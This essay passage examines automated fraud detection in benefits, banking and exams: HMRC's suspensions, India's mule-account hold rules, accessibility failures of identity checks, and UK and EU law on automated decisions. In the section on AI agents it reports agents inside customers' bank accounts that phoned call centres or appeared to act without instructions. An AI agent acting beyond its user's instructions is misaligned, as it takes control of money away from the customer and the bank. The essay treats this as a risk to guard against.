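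A before-and-after comparison can't show which change caused a result when several things changed at once. The figure of 5,327 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a comparison. HMRC already held records that would have cleared those people before it stopped their money, although the rollout's check was less strict than the pilot's and might have cleared slightly more people.

The pilot could have been more useful if HMRC had written to a random half of the flagged families before deciding whether to suspend them, and suspended the other half at once. It could then have compared how many in each group replied, how much money it lost and how the eligible families fared. By 2026 HMRC could hardly justify suspending people at random, because it knew how many would be eligible.

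### What HMRC gained by suspending first

HMRC estimated that the rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. Those savings came from finding ineligible claims, and HMRC would have found most of them by asking first and stopping payments to anyone who failed to answer. Suspending payments before claimants answered saved only the benefit that HMRC would otherwise have paid during the month they had to reply.

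Families on child benefit have 1.7 children on average, which at 2026–27 rates comes to about £171 a month. A month's benefit for the 9,010 ineligible claimants is therefore about £1.5 million, or £109 for each of the 14,156 others. If the hardship, worry and hours spent collecting bank statements were equivalent to more than £109 per eligible family on average, suspending first did more harm than good. It probably did, because about a quarter of eligible families were still waiting for a decision in mid-November, and about 1,000 at the end of the year. The same calculation for the pilot gives £272, so suspending first was easier to defend there. Even that figure may be too high, because HMRC can ask ineligible claimants to repay the money, though collecting it from people abroad is difficult.

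### The changes and the auditors' verdict

In October and November 2025 HMRC ran a simpler payroll check on the open cases and restored 5,327 payments automatically. It apologised, let people confirm their eligibility by phone, gave them four more weeks to reply and offered compensation for financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63.

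HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026 and again made the payroll check the first step. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before payments stop, and need two kinds of evidence instead of four. The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland, and uses the long form only for claimants whose first answers suggest they need it. HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week at first and 100 from late April. It checked how each case was handled and phoned claimants to see whether they had understood the letters.

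The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had been "suspending payments for more eligible claimants than it needed to". It traced this to weak management. No senior official was responsible for the project, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the changes. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it had taken on average to restore a payment. The auditors recommended that HMRC measure claimants' experience as well as the fraud and error it finds. They also found the savings significant and urged HMRC to keep trying new methods.

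### India's rules on disputed money

A bank can lose a customer's savings in one transfer, whereas child benefit losses build up slowly. India has just written rules to deal with "money mules", people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money, sometimes without the owner knowing. Gupta (2026), in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It*, cites a report that a shared register listed 3.29 million such accounts by June 2026. AMLEGALS's *Mule Accounts and Cyber Fraud* reports that about 26 of 53 banks had adopted MuleHunter AI, a detector for mule accounts, by February.

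Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* describes how, until now, one disputed payment could lead a bank to freeze a customer's whole account. If ₹2,000 of suspect money reaches an account holding ₹80,000, a full freeze locks up 40 times the sum in dispute. Even a simple threshold, the crudest kind of detector, can allegedly trigger a step this harsh. In *M/S S.S. Enterprises vs Uco Bank & Ors* (2026), a business asked the Delhi High Court to strike down a UCO Bank circular that, it said, let the bank block withdrawals merely because an account had passed an internal limit.

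In August 2026 the Supreme Court told the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, to issue a standard procedure for dealing with mule accounts (News On AIR's *Supreme Court asks RBI to prepare SOP for dealing with mule accounts* (2026)). Under the draft the RBI published in September, banks would normally hold only the disputed sum and could hold a whole account only as a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). The RBI issued the final rules on 27 November, with shorter deadlines.

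| | September draft | Final rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the customer to explain | 20 days | 7 days |
| Time for the bank to decide after that | 10 days | 7 days |
| Longest hold without a legal order | 60 days | 30 days, if the bank's own checks satisfy it |
| Latest start | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

*RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (Gupta, Business Standard, 2026) reports that banks may place a hold only when suspicion is high, and quotes the final text of the rules: "All accounts involving suspicious transactions are not necessarily highly suspicious accounts". A more senior official must approve each hold, and the RBI warns banks against holding whole accounts mechanically. The bank must promptly tell the customer why it has acted, how she can get the hold lifted and whom to contact. It must also keep records of each hold for five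 years, which would let the RBI count how many holds proved mistaken.

The shorter deadlines help customers who can reply quickly. But if a customer gives no explanation, the bank has to report the matter to the police, so an innocent customer who spends a week in hospital could reach the highest level of escalation. The definition of a highly suspicious account also covers people who received stolen money unknowingly, which could include a shopkeeper who sold a phone to a thief. The release on day 31 isn't guaranteed either, because it depends on the bank being satisfied with its own further checks.

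Gupta is most concerned about small co-operative banks, which have the same duties as large ones but can't run a fraud desk day and night. HMRC's use of temporary staff suggests this concern is reasonable.

### Stolen money moves in minutes

The best argument for acting before contacting the customer is that a thief can pass stolen money through several accounts within minutes. A bank that waits for the customer to return its call may find the money gone. The FCA's figures on refunds don't weaken this argument much, because a refund moves the loss to the banks and the criminal keeps the money.

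The argument supports a hold, but not every harsher step. When a firm calculates the expected-cost threshold for a hold, it should count only the money that would be lost while it waits for an answer. For child benefit, that was about £171 a family. For a £40,000 transfer to a stranger, it is the full amount. If a four-hour hold on that transfer costs an innocent customer £50, the hold is justified once the probability of fraud exceeds about 0.12%, or one fraud for every 800 innocent customers delayed. Freezing the rest of the account, closing it or calling the police would do nothing more to save the £40,000.

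British law follows this logic but requires more evidence. Since October 2024, payment firms have been able to delay an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody is defrauding the payer. They must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless the law forbids this, and cover any resulting interest or charges. "Reasonable grounds" surely means more than a one in 800 chance of fraud. The law therefore lets through some fraud that a pure cost calculation would stop, so that fewer honest payments are delayed.

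If criminals are moving money through an account, a partial hold on one sum doesn't stop the next victim's money from passing through. This is a reason to hold the whole account, as the Indian rules allow for highly suspicious ones. But a debit hold stops only outgoing money, so the customer's wages can still come in, and the bank can still leave her enough for food and rent. If the bank can trace the suspect sums, it can also hold each one as it arrives.

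In Singapore, the police can order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is being scammed. The customer can appeal and ask for money for daily expenses. Gupta notes that this law protects people who are being deceived, while India's law targets suspicious accounts. Having the police decide avoids relying on a bank that may be thinking of its own liability, but it is probably slower. A bank could place a hold of a few hours while the police decide.

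### Asking may warn a criminal

Whether a question tips off a wrongdoer depends on who receives it. When a bank asks a cardholder about an odd payment, she is the possible victim, and the question does no harm unless the thief has her phone. A customer who is being scammed is also a victim, but the scammer may have coached her to lie. Asking her may then be useless, and delaying the payment may help more by giving her time to talk to somebody else.

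Questioning a flagged customer is risky when he may be the criminal, as with a suspected money mule. He could respond by emptying the account, forging documents or working out what set off the alarm. The Indian rules deal with much of this risk by having the bank place the hold first and tell the customer straight afterwards, when the disputed money can no longer move. The bank can also ask what a payment was for without revealing which rule flagged it.

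Questioning a suspect still has a downside, because he may abandon other accounts that the bank hasn't yet connected to him, and the police may lose the chance to watch him. That can justify silence in a large organised case, preferably at the request of the police. Laws that keep money-laundering reports secret may also limit what the bank can say. But silence is a bad general policy. In the worked example, a bank that asked nothing to avoid warning 800 fraudsters would deny 9,990 innocent customers the chance to explain.

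### How long a hold can last

A hold does more harm to an innocent customer each day it lasts. Suppose that £3,000 is at risk, and that a hold costs an innocent customer £20 on the first day but £2,000 once it has lasted two weeks and she has missed her rent. The hold is then justified only if the probability of fraud is above 0.7% on the first day, and above 40% after two weeks. A bank that was right to hold the money at first should usually release it after two weeks if it has learned nothing since then.

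A fixed deadline on a hold is crude, because the bank must decide by a set date whatever it has found out. Criminals can try to outlast it, which is a reason to let the police or a court extend a hold in particular cases. Without a deadline, a bank under pressure over fraud has little reason to finish its enquiries, since the delay mostly hurts the customer.

Victims of fraud wait too, because some of the money in frozen accounts is theirs. Roy reports in *Digital arrest scams* that on 30 November 2026 India's Supreme Court directed banks to release frozen money to victims within 48 hours of a refund order.

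## Identity and security checks that some customers cannot pass

A customer whose payment is on hold can get it released quickly only if she provides the proof the bank asks for, usually by passing an extra check such as a code sent by text, a face scan or a picture puzzle. Most people pass in about a minute, so firms treat the check as one of the mildest responses to a flagged customer. For a customer who can't pass, the check amounts to a refusal, and the firm may also count her failure as further evidence of fraud.

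### What a failed check proves

The example bank flagged 10,790 payments, of which 800, or 7.4%, were fraudulent. Suppose it sends a security check to all of those customers, and 80% of the fraudsters and 5% of the innocent customers fail. Then 640 fraudsters and about 500 innocent people fail, so a failure raises the probability of fraud from 7.4% to 56%.

Suppose a group of customers starts with the same 7.4% probability of fraud, but has a disability that makes 40% of the innocent ones fail the check. A failure then raises the probability of fraud to only 14%, because fraudsters fail just twice as often as innocent customers in this group, compared with 16 times as often as most innocent customers.

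| Innocent customers who fail | Probability of fraud after a failure | Probability of fraud after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 56% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 14% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

Even at a 40% failure rate, a pass is good evidence of innocence, so the check helps members of the group who pass. The harm comes from how the bank interprets a failure. In the earlier example with a further £3,000 at risk, freezing the account was better than declining the payment once the probability of fraud passed about 40%. A bank that assumed a 56% probability of fraud for everyone who failed would freeze the accounts of people whose actual probability was 14%.

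The bank's statistics would hardly show the problem. If 200 of the innocent customers it flagged belonged to the group, about 80 of them would fail the check, and the share of fraud among all failures would drop only from 56% to 53%.

Adding a second check can make things worse. If the bank treats it as independent evidence with the same error rates, two failures put the probability of fraud at 95%, which is enough for a freeze even with £500 at stake. But a woman whose tremor made her fail a typing check will probably run out of time entering a code as well. If everyone in her group who fails the first check also fails the second, the second failure adds no evidence against her, and the probability stays at 14% or slightly below.

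### Picture and sound puzzles

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to tell people from automated programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out photos of pedestrian crossings. A blind customer can't see the pictures, and the site can't include a description for her screen reader because programs could read it too. Many puzzles therefore have a sound version, with words spoken over noise, but people who are both deaf and blind can't use it and almost everyone finds it hard. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft from the web's main standards body, describes a test in which four people with good hearing found Hotmail's sound puzzle unintelligible. It also cites researchers who beat Google's sound puzzle 90% of the time with Google's own speech recognition.

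Respondents ranked CAPTCHAs as the web's most troublesome feature, by a notable margin, in *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, from the US accessibility organisation WebAIM. The survey received 1,539 responses in the winter of 2023–24. WebAIM did not control who answered, so the survey is better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact size. Respondents with disabilities were twice as likely as other respondents to rank CAPTCHAs as a problem.

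Public services use these puzzles too. In September 2025 Luxembourg's government scanned 821 public websites and found a CAPTCHA on 101 of them, including 53 with picture puzzles, according to accessibilite.public.lu's *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025). The scan could detect only 13 CAPTCHA products, so the true number is probably higher. One government form included the question "what is half of 10?", which can stop someone with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers.

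Newer systems try to avoid puzzles by scoring the visitor's browser and movements, and they use the score to decide who has to solve one. Screen reader users generally move around a page with the keyboard, so they can look less human than people who use a mouse. W3C reports that keyboard users of one version of Google's reCAPTCHA often got the old picture puzzle, which depends on sight. Some who asked for the sound version instead got a message that their computer might be sending automated queries.

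One alternative is a proof-of-work check, which requires no action from the customer. The visitor's computer does a calculation that takes a few seconds, which is trivial for one customer but adds up to a lot of computing for somebody running a million automated visits. The calculation can be slow on old computers. The check also does not verify who is using the computer, so it suits a contact form or a sign-up page better than a disputed payment.

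### Face scans

A face scan for a bank app usually has two parts. The software turns the customer's face into a list of numbers and accepts it if it is close enough to the list from a stored photo. It may also ask her to blink, smile or turn her head, to check that the camera isn't pointed at a picture. Surgery, swelling or a growing scar can make the comparison fail. Facial paralysis can prevent a customer from passing the movement test, and a blind customer may not be able to centre her face in the frame.

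The best direct evidence comes from Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*, which surveyed only 60 people in late 2024. Their conditions ranged from burns to Moebius syndrome, which paralyses the face. Of those who had tried bank apps or similar secure apps, 21% said the face check worked every time and 14% said it never did. One respondent was locked out of a bank account until the branch got head office to switch the face check off. Another could not make transfers because they could not finish the set-up. A third had given up and wrote of the "dread" of a day when face scans were the only way to bank independently.

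The 14% is at most eight people, and the campaign group recruited respondents through its own channels and its members', which probably attracted people with bad experiences. The survey had no comparison group, and some failures may have been ordinary glitches. Still, if 14% of innocent customers with facial differences failed a scan that 80% of fraudsters failed, a failure in the example would mean a 31% chance of fraud instead of 56%. In the survey, people whose faces move differently also seemed to have more trouble, which would fit a problem with the blink test, but the numbers were too small to settle it.

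Nobody seems to have measured these failure rates properly. *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*, a newsletter article on software that guesses a person's age, contrasts this lack of data with the gaps in accuracy that testers have measured by skin tone and gender. A bank could commission a test of the failure rates in its own app.

### Voices, typing and mouse movements

Some banks identify callers by comparing their voices with measurements from an earlier recording. A stroke, Parkinson's disease or throat surgery can change a voice so much that it no longer matches, and when a deaf customer phones through a relay service, the bank hears the operator's voice. People who expect to lose their speech sometimes record it in advance and later talk through a synthetic copy. A system that looks for cloned voices could correctly flag that copy as a clone and reject the customer. Criminals can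 clone voices too, so a voice check may also let in thieves. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an AI copy of his voice.

Typing and mouse checks run in the background, recording how long a customer holds each key, how quickly she moves to the next one and how the pointer travels. They compare these patterns with her own past behavior or with known fraud. Dictation software enters a whole sentence at once, which can look like a thief pasting a stolen address. A person with a tremor may type very differently before and after taking medicine. A customer who uses a single switch to step through the buttons on a screen makes no mouse movements. Comparing a customer with her own history helps, but only while her condition and equipment stay the same.

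### Codes that expire

Some one-time codes expire within 30 to 60 seconds, according to *Locked Out*, from the same newsletter. In that time, a customer using a keyboard or switch has to find the message, hear or read the code, return to the bank's page and locate the right box.

In *Broken Access*, the most detailed test, Akanda, Mahdad and Saxena (2026) tried 12 login methods with six screen readers on computers and phones. Several screen readers read the login code as a number, so "123 456" came out as "one hundred twenty-three, four hundred fifty-six". Some could not read the code at all, because the app hid it behind asterisks or didn't make it available to them. When the code came by phone call, the recorded voice and the screen reader spoke at the same time. The call could also disconnect the headphones and switch on the loudspeaker, so anybody nearby could hear the code.

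The team also transcribed what each screen reader said and compared it with the text on the screen. An ordinary news article scored between 75% and 90%, while login instructions scored under 50% in 22 of 33 combinations. These scores can't be turned into a failure rate, because no blind people took part and skipping a slogan lowers the score as well as skipping an instruction. Specific faults, such as a code that no screen reader could pronounce, don't depend on the scoring.

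Poorly designed checks also make disabled customers easier to defraud. A screen reader pronounces "bankofamerica" and a fake "bankoffamerica" alike, so the usual advice to check the address before entering a code doesn't help its users much. O'Connor argues in *The customer authentication gap banks can't afford to ignore* that inaccessible login is a security problem as well as an inconvenience.

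Customers without the right device also have trouble with these checks. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5305359*, a British complaint, a Santander customer with no mobile phone could not receive the code he needed to order a chequebook online. The bank's chatbot told him to ring, and placing the order took about an hour in all. This is one case and the loss was small, but an hour's delay would matter more to a customer who needed to release a rent payment. The FCA says in its guidance that payment firms may need to offer methods that don't rely on a mobile phone. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for new payment rules would go further and forbid firms to depend on a single technology, such as a smartphone.

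### Exam software

Students meet these checks in online exams. Monitoring software confirms the student's face, watches through the webcam and microphone, and uses fixed limits and learned models to flag possible cheating. Guidance on responsible AI from inclusivedesign.ca warns that the software may misread assistive devices, unusual eye movements and physical differences. It gives these as illustrative examples and doesn't count cases. But the software could easily flag a student with involuntary eye movements for looking away from the screen, a student with a screen reader for having a second voice in the room, or a student with bowel disease for leaving her chair.

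The available figures on exam-monitoring software cover all candidates and don't show how many of those flagged were disabled. In December 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that software had flagged over a third of the nearly 9,000 people who took California's bar exam online. Some were told that their eyes had been out of the camera's view. Most of the flags were probably false, since a third of the candidates are unlikely to have cheated.

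It is also unclear whether exam-proctoring software catches cheats. Laura Bergmans and colleagues tested one product, Proctorio, on 30 computing students in the Netherlands in 2021. Six had been told to cheat, and Proctorio flagged none of them. Six students are too few to rule out a catch rate of a third, but if the rate is low, a flag on a disabled student is very weak evidence of cheating. A university would learn more by asking her why she looked away, but the reviewers who might ask often have heavy workloads and little time, according to inclusivedesign.ca.

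### Software that acts for the customer

Many of these checks test whether a person is operating the account by hand. Digital Transactions' commentary *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* says banks built their fraud controls on the assumption that a person is behind every session. Banks could recognize older automated programs by their timing, their route through the site and their device. Screen readers and dictation software never fit these controls well, but so few customers used them that banks could overlook the mistakes.

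AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks such as paying a bill, have made it common for software to operate an innocent customer's account. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.1% of sessions are fraudulent, and that software operates the account in half of fraudulent sessions and 0.1% of innocent ones. A session run by software then has a 33% chance of being fraudulent. If customers' use of agents raises the share of innocent sessions run by software to 10%, that chance falls to 0.5%.

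*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 22 October 2026, described unvetted AI agents working inside customers' accounts at major US banks. Usually the customer had given the agent permission and her login details, which breaks most banks' rules. In other cases agents had phoned call centres or appeared to act without instructions. Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent did, according to the report. It relies on unnamed sources and doesn't give the number of cases, and Morgan Stanley said it had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* cites a survey by Darwinium, a company that sells fraud detection, in which 52% of banks said they couldn't distinguish good agent traffic from bad, against about 40% across industries.

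Disabled customers have more reason than others to use software that operates websites for them. Of the 1,780 people who answered WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* in the summer of 2026, 40.6% commonly used AI for guidance in online tasks. Guidance may mean only that the AI explains a page, so the share who let it operate the page is probably lower. Some blind people also use language models to solve picture puzzles, with a high success rate according to accessibilite.public.lu. The website cannot tell these customers from a criminal's program that solves the puzzle.

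Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them. These limits are understandable while nobody can tell a helpful agent from a hijacked one, because an agent with a customer's full login can empty the account. But a block based on behaviour may also catch screen readers, because some agents navigate pages using the labels that developers write for screen readers. Most banks are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent view an account but not make payments. That is enough for a budgeting app, but not for a customer with paralysed hands who needs the agent to pay the gas bill.

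A better approach is to give the customer's AI agent its own login, with limits that the customer sets. The bank can then tell which sessions belong to an agent and check whether each action is permitted. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes an early version at Robinhood, a US brokerage, which keeps the agent's money in a separate account with spending limits and an off switch. Robinhood leaves the risk with the customer, though. If a customer needs an agent because of a disability, a bank that makes her pay for the agent's mistakes is charging her for the adjustment. Human carers, who often have to borrow the customer's password, could use the same kind of login.

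### Another way to prove it

The simplest remedy is to offer a choice of checks that depend on different abilities. Offering a sound puzzle as well as a picture puzzle still excludes a deafblind customer, and offering a fingerprint scan as well as a face scan excludes someone who has neither clear prints nor a typical face. A choice of a call to a number already on file, a small security key, a card reader or a branch visit covers far more people. The alternative also has to be usable. A customer who can't complete a face scan gains little if she has to upload a passport photo instead, through a form that her screen reader can't operate.

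Some customers will fail every automatic check, so they need to be able to reach a member of staff. One respondent to Face Equality International gave up registering with an online health service because its software couldn't match her face to her identity photo and no human was available to help. Staff also need the power to switch off the failed check for that customer. Otherwise she may get through once and then face the same check the next time she uses the service.

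The bank should therefore remember the result, as a pharmacy could for a patient on a stable high dose. It only has to record "phone this customer instead of scanning her face" and does not need to know why. Privacy Pass, a browser tool that W3C describes, applies a similar idea to puzzles. A visitor who solves one puzzle gets anonymous tokens that answer later ones in the background.

Businesses can offer customers another check without asking for a diagnosis. W3C notes that disabled people and their organisations usually strongly oppose a register of disabled users that websites could consult, because of the stigma and loss of privacy. A register could also help criminals choose victims. Akanda and colleagues showed that a website can already detect some screen readers through the browser. If every customer can pick another check from a menu, the choice reveals nothing about anyone's health.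 The menu also helps people whom disability law doesn't cover, such as a man with a broken wrist or no phone signal.

### Would an easier route attract fraudsters?

Offering a second check through a help desk to customers who fail the first would attract some criminals, and it would give every thief another chance to pass. Criminals like to phone help desks because a sympathetic employee can be easier to fool than a computer. The 2025 cyberattack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer began with impersonation, according to its chairman.

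This cost depends on what happens to people who fail. Suppose the bank lets any of the 10,790 flagged customers who fail the first check try a different, independent check with the same error rates. The number of fraudsters who get through rises from 160 to 288, and the extra 128 frauds cost £64,000. The number of innocent customers who fail drops from about 500 to 25. Offering the second check is worthwhile if a failure costs an innocent customer more than about £135, which is far more than the £20 cost of a declined payment and far less than the £2,000 cost of a frozen account.

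For the group in which 40% fail the first check, the break-even figure is only about £17, provided that the second check suits them as well as the first suits everyone else. So the bank should offer them an alternative even when it would otherwise only decline the payment. If customers choose their check in advance, the bank can do this without knowing which customers are in this group. A thief who takes over an account can't benefit from a preference its owner set earlier, unless it happens to suit him. If he tries to change it, the bank can confirm the change through the old check and delay it for a few days.

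When staff verify a customer by phone instead, they should call only a number that has been on file for some time and keep the disputed payment on hold until they finish. That way, a thief cannot get the money just by reaching a staff member. The customer still has to prove who she is, which will sometimes take longer than a face scan.

The objection also assumes that the ordinary route keeps fraudsters out, but puzzles and voice checks are becoming less effective at this. If AI tools let 80% of fraudsters pass a puzzle that 40% of innocent blind customers fail, a failure lowers the probability of fraud from 7.4% to about 4%.

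## Telling the customer, hearing the appeal and repairing the damage

A customer who proves her identity can still lose her account if the bank doubts something else, such as where a deposit came from or what a transfer was for. She can't settle that doubt unless someone tells her what it is.

### What a flagged customer needs to know

To answer a flag, a customer needs to know that the firm has acted, what she has to explain, who can reverse the decision and when that person must decide. Michigan's unemployment agency failed even to tell people that they were under suspicion. From 2013 to 2015 it used MiDAS, a detector that compared claimants' reports with their employers'. When the two disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant questions, often through an online account that she no longer checked. If she didn't reply in time, the system recorded fraud, and she had to repay the money with heavy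 penalties. The agency later rechecked about 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without staff involvement, and about 93% were wrong.

A notice also needs to give a reason that the customer can rebut. Uber suspended some drivers because its systems flagged them as possibly taking needless detours or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete, according to a news report carried by Euronext. A driver told only that he is suspected of fraud can do little but deny it, but if Uber identifies the trip, he can explain, for example, that the police had closed the road.

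Specific reasons help fraudsters invent answers, as some firms fear, but they help innocent people far more. Suppose the example bank holds all 10,790 payments it flags, of which 800 are fraudulent. Using invented rates, suppose a vague notice leads 40% of innocent customers and 5% of fraudsters to give an answer that satisfies the bank. With a specific reason, 90% of innocent customers and 15% of fraudsters do.

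| | Vague notice | Specific reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innocent customers who clear themselves | 3,996 | 8,991 |
| Fraudsters who talk their way out | 40 | 120 |
| Share of fraud among everyone else | 11.3% | 40.5% |

Giving the specific reason lets through 80 more frauds, which cost £40,000, and releases 4,995 more innocent customers. This is worthwhile if staying blocked costs each of those customers more than about £8. If fraudsters also learn from the reasons how to avoid detection, and the detector catches 70% of fraud instead of 80%, the additional fraud costs another £50,000. The break-even figure then rises to about £18, slightly less than the £20 cost of a declined payment.

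As the table's last row shows, a bad answer to a vague notice proves little, because most innocent people couldn't have given a good one. It is much stronger evidence when the question was specific.

The person who hears the appeal needs a record of why the firm acted. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) found that some firms had kept no file on a closed account, or only a brief and unclear one. Many had listed "other" as the reason for large numbers of refusals and closures, and several changed the recorded reasons after checking by hand. If the firm didn't record why it closed an account, a reviewer can't test the decision and may invent a reason for it.

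### Who has to prove what

The customer usually has the documents that explain her behaviour, such as a payslip or an invoice, so it is reasonable for the bank to ask her for them. But the bank should still have to prove fraud before it closes her account or keeps her money for long. Otherwise she has to prove that she didn't commit fraud, and evidence of that is often hard to find.

The longer the bank has held the money, the stronger its evidence of fraud should have to be. In the earlier example with £3,000 at risk, the probability of fraud needed to justify the hold rose from 0.7% on the first day to about 40% after two weeks. If the customer gives an explanation that fits the records, the bank should check it promptly or release the money. If the deadline passes and the bank can't show that fraud is likely, it should release the money even if some doubt remains.

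English courts make a bank that delayed a customer's payment prove that it really suspected money laundering. This burden is light, because the bank doesn't have to prove that the customer did anything wrong. In *Shah v HSBC Private Bank*, a customer sued for more than $300 million in losses after HSBC delayed four of his transfers in 2006 and 2007 while it reported its suspicions to the authorities. The Court of Appeal decided in 2010 that HSBC would have to prove its staff's suspicion at trial, and in 2012 the bank did so and won. A trial that comes about five years after the delay is also too late to help a customer who needs the money for rent.

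US credit-reporting law protects the accused person better. If she disputes an entry in a consumer report, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate and must delete anything it can't verify, so the accusation comes off the report if the firm that made it can't support it in time.

Some patient fraudsters will outlast any deadline, so a court or an independent official should be able to extend a hold in particular cases.

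### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. A firm may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In most cases it must also let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human step in. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the test for whether software decided alone as whether a human had any "meaningful" involvement.

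The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the law broadly in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It decided that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sells fraud scores could be responsible for decisions that shops base on them.

In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a phone company in Austria that had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the firm claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator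 or court, which decides how much she may see.

The Dutch data protection authority gave Uber the largest fine for automated decisions, €824,990,000, over events between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. It found that Uber's software had suspended drivers automatically, temporarily for suspected fraud and sometimes permanently for low ratings, and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about this. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that even the temporary suspensions counted as significant because drivers couldn't earn while suspended. A bank that let software alone freeze somebody's wages would probably fail the same test.

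Uber says the suspensions were usually brief and it never closed an account permanently without human review. It has stopped the practices at issue and appealed the fine, and no court had given a final ruling by October, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

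### The British rules since February 2026

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now relaxed it. Since section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came fully into force on 5 February 2026, most automated decisions have been lawful if the firm provides four safeguards. It must tell the customer about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

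Software alone still may not make a significant decision using health data unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision meets a legal test that includes a substantial public interest. A pharmacy whose fraud detection system refused large prescriptions without a pharmacist's involvement would have to meet one of these conditions.

The other restriction concerns a new legal basis called recognised legitimate interests. Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that it lets firms process data for purposes such as preventing crime without first weighing their interests against the customer's. A firm that relies on it may not leave significant decisions to software alone, so a bank that wants to automate its freezes needs another legal basis and will usually have to do the weighing.

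The Act sets no deadline for the human review and doesn't specify how detailed the information must be, although ministers can add such rules. The safeguards don't apply if a person had a meaningful part in the decision. In the child benefit scheme, HMRC said that staff had made every suspension. If that involvement counted as meaningful, families in a similar scheme today would have none of the four rights, even if staff had almost nothing to check.

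Detailed guidance on automated decisions isn't final. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the regulator, published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026. The Information Commission replaced the ICO in September, and on 13 November it still described its guidance as forthcoming in ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

### Ninety days' notice, with exceptions

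Account closures have separate rules. Since *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) came into force on 28 April 2026, a bank that closes an account must give the customer 90 days' notice instead of two months, explain its reasons in enough detail for her to understand them, and tell her how to complain. The old rules didn't require an explanation, and the Treasury had evidence that customers were unlikely to understand why they had lost their accounts. It expects the changes to cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years (HM Treasury, *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)*, 2025).

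The new rights cover only contracts that began on or after 28 April 2026, so most people with a British bank account don't have them yet. A bank also doesn't have to give notice or reasons if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has used the account for a serious crime, including fraud. An earlier draft required the bank to reasonably believe this, but HM Treasury lowered the standard after firms objected that belief would be too hard to establish, given the lower standard in other financial-crime rules.

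The same regulations have a milder exception for customers who abuse staff or who gave false information when they joined. The bank can skip the 90 days but must still send its reasons without delay, unless another law prevents it. A customer who threatened a cashier therefore gets a written explanation, while one whom a detector wrongly linked to fraud may get nothing. Banks need to be able to close a criminal's account quickly, but applying the milder exception to suspected crime would have let them do so while leaving some innocent customers a chance to reply.

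Another exception applies when a bank can't complete its legally required checks on a customer. Charities told the FCA that many people struggle with these checks because banks' requests are hard to understand or comply with. A customer can therefore lose her account without notice because she didn't understand what the bank was asking for.

### How far secrecy reaches

Banks often cite money-laundering law when they refuse to explain a freeze. In Britain, bank staff commit an offence if they reveal that the bank has reported a customer and the disclosure is likely to harm an investigation. US law forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it. A bank therefore has good reason to keep the report itself secret.

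A bank can still tell a customer that it has put her money on hold, and she will soon find out anyway when her card stops working. If the bank sends the same notice to everybody whose money it puts on hold, whether or not it has filed a report, the notice won't reveal which customers were reported. It can name the payment, ask for an invoice, and give a phone number and a date.

A secret investigation can also have a time limit. When a British bank asks the authorities for permission to make a suspicious payment, they have seven working days to refuse. A refusal stops the payment for 31 days, and a court can extend this by up to 186 days in total. If nobody has obtained an order over the money by then, the bank can pay without committing a money-laundering offence.

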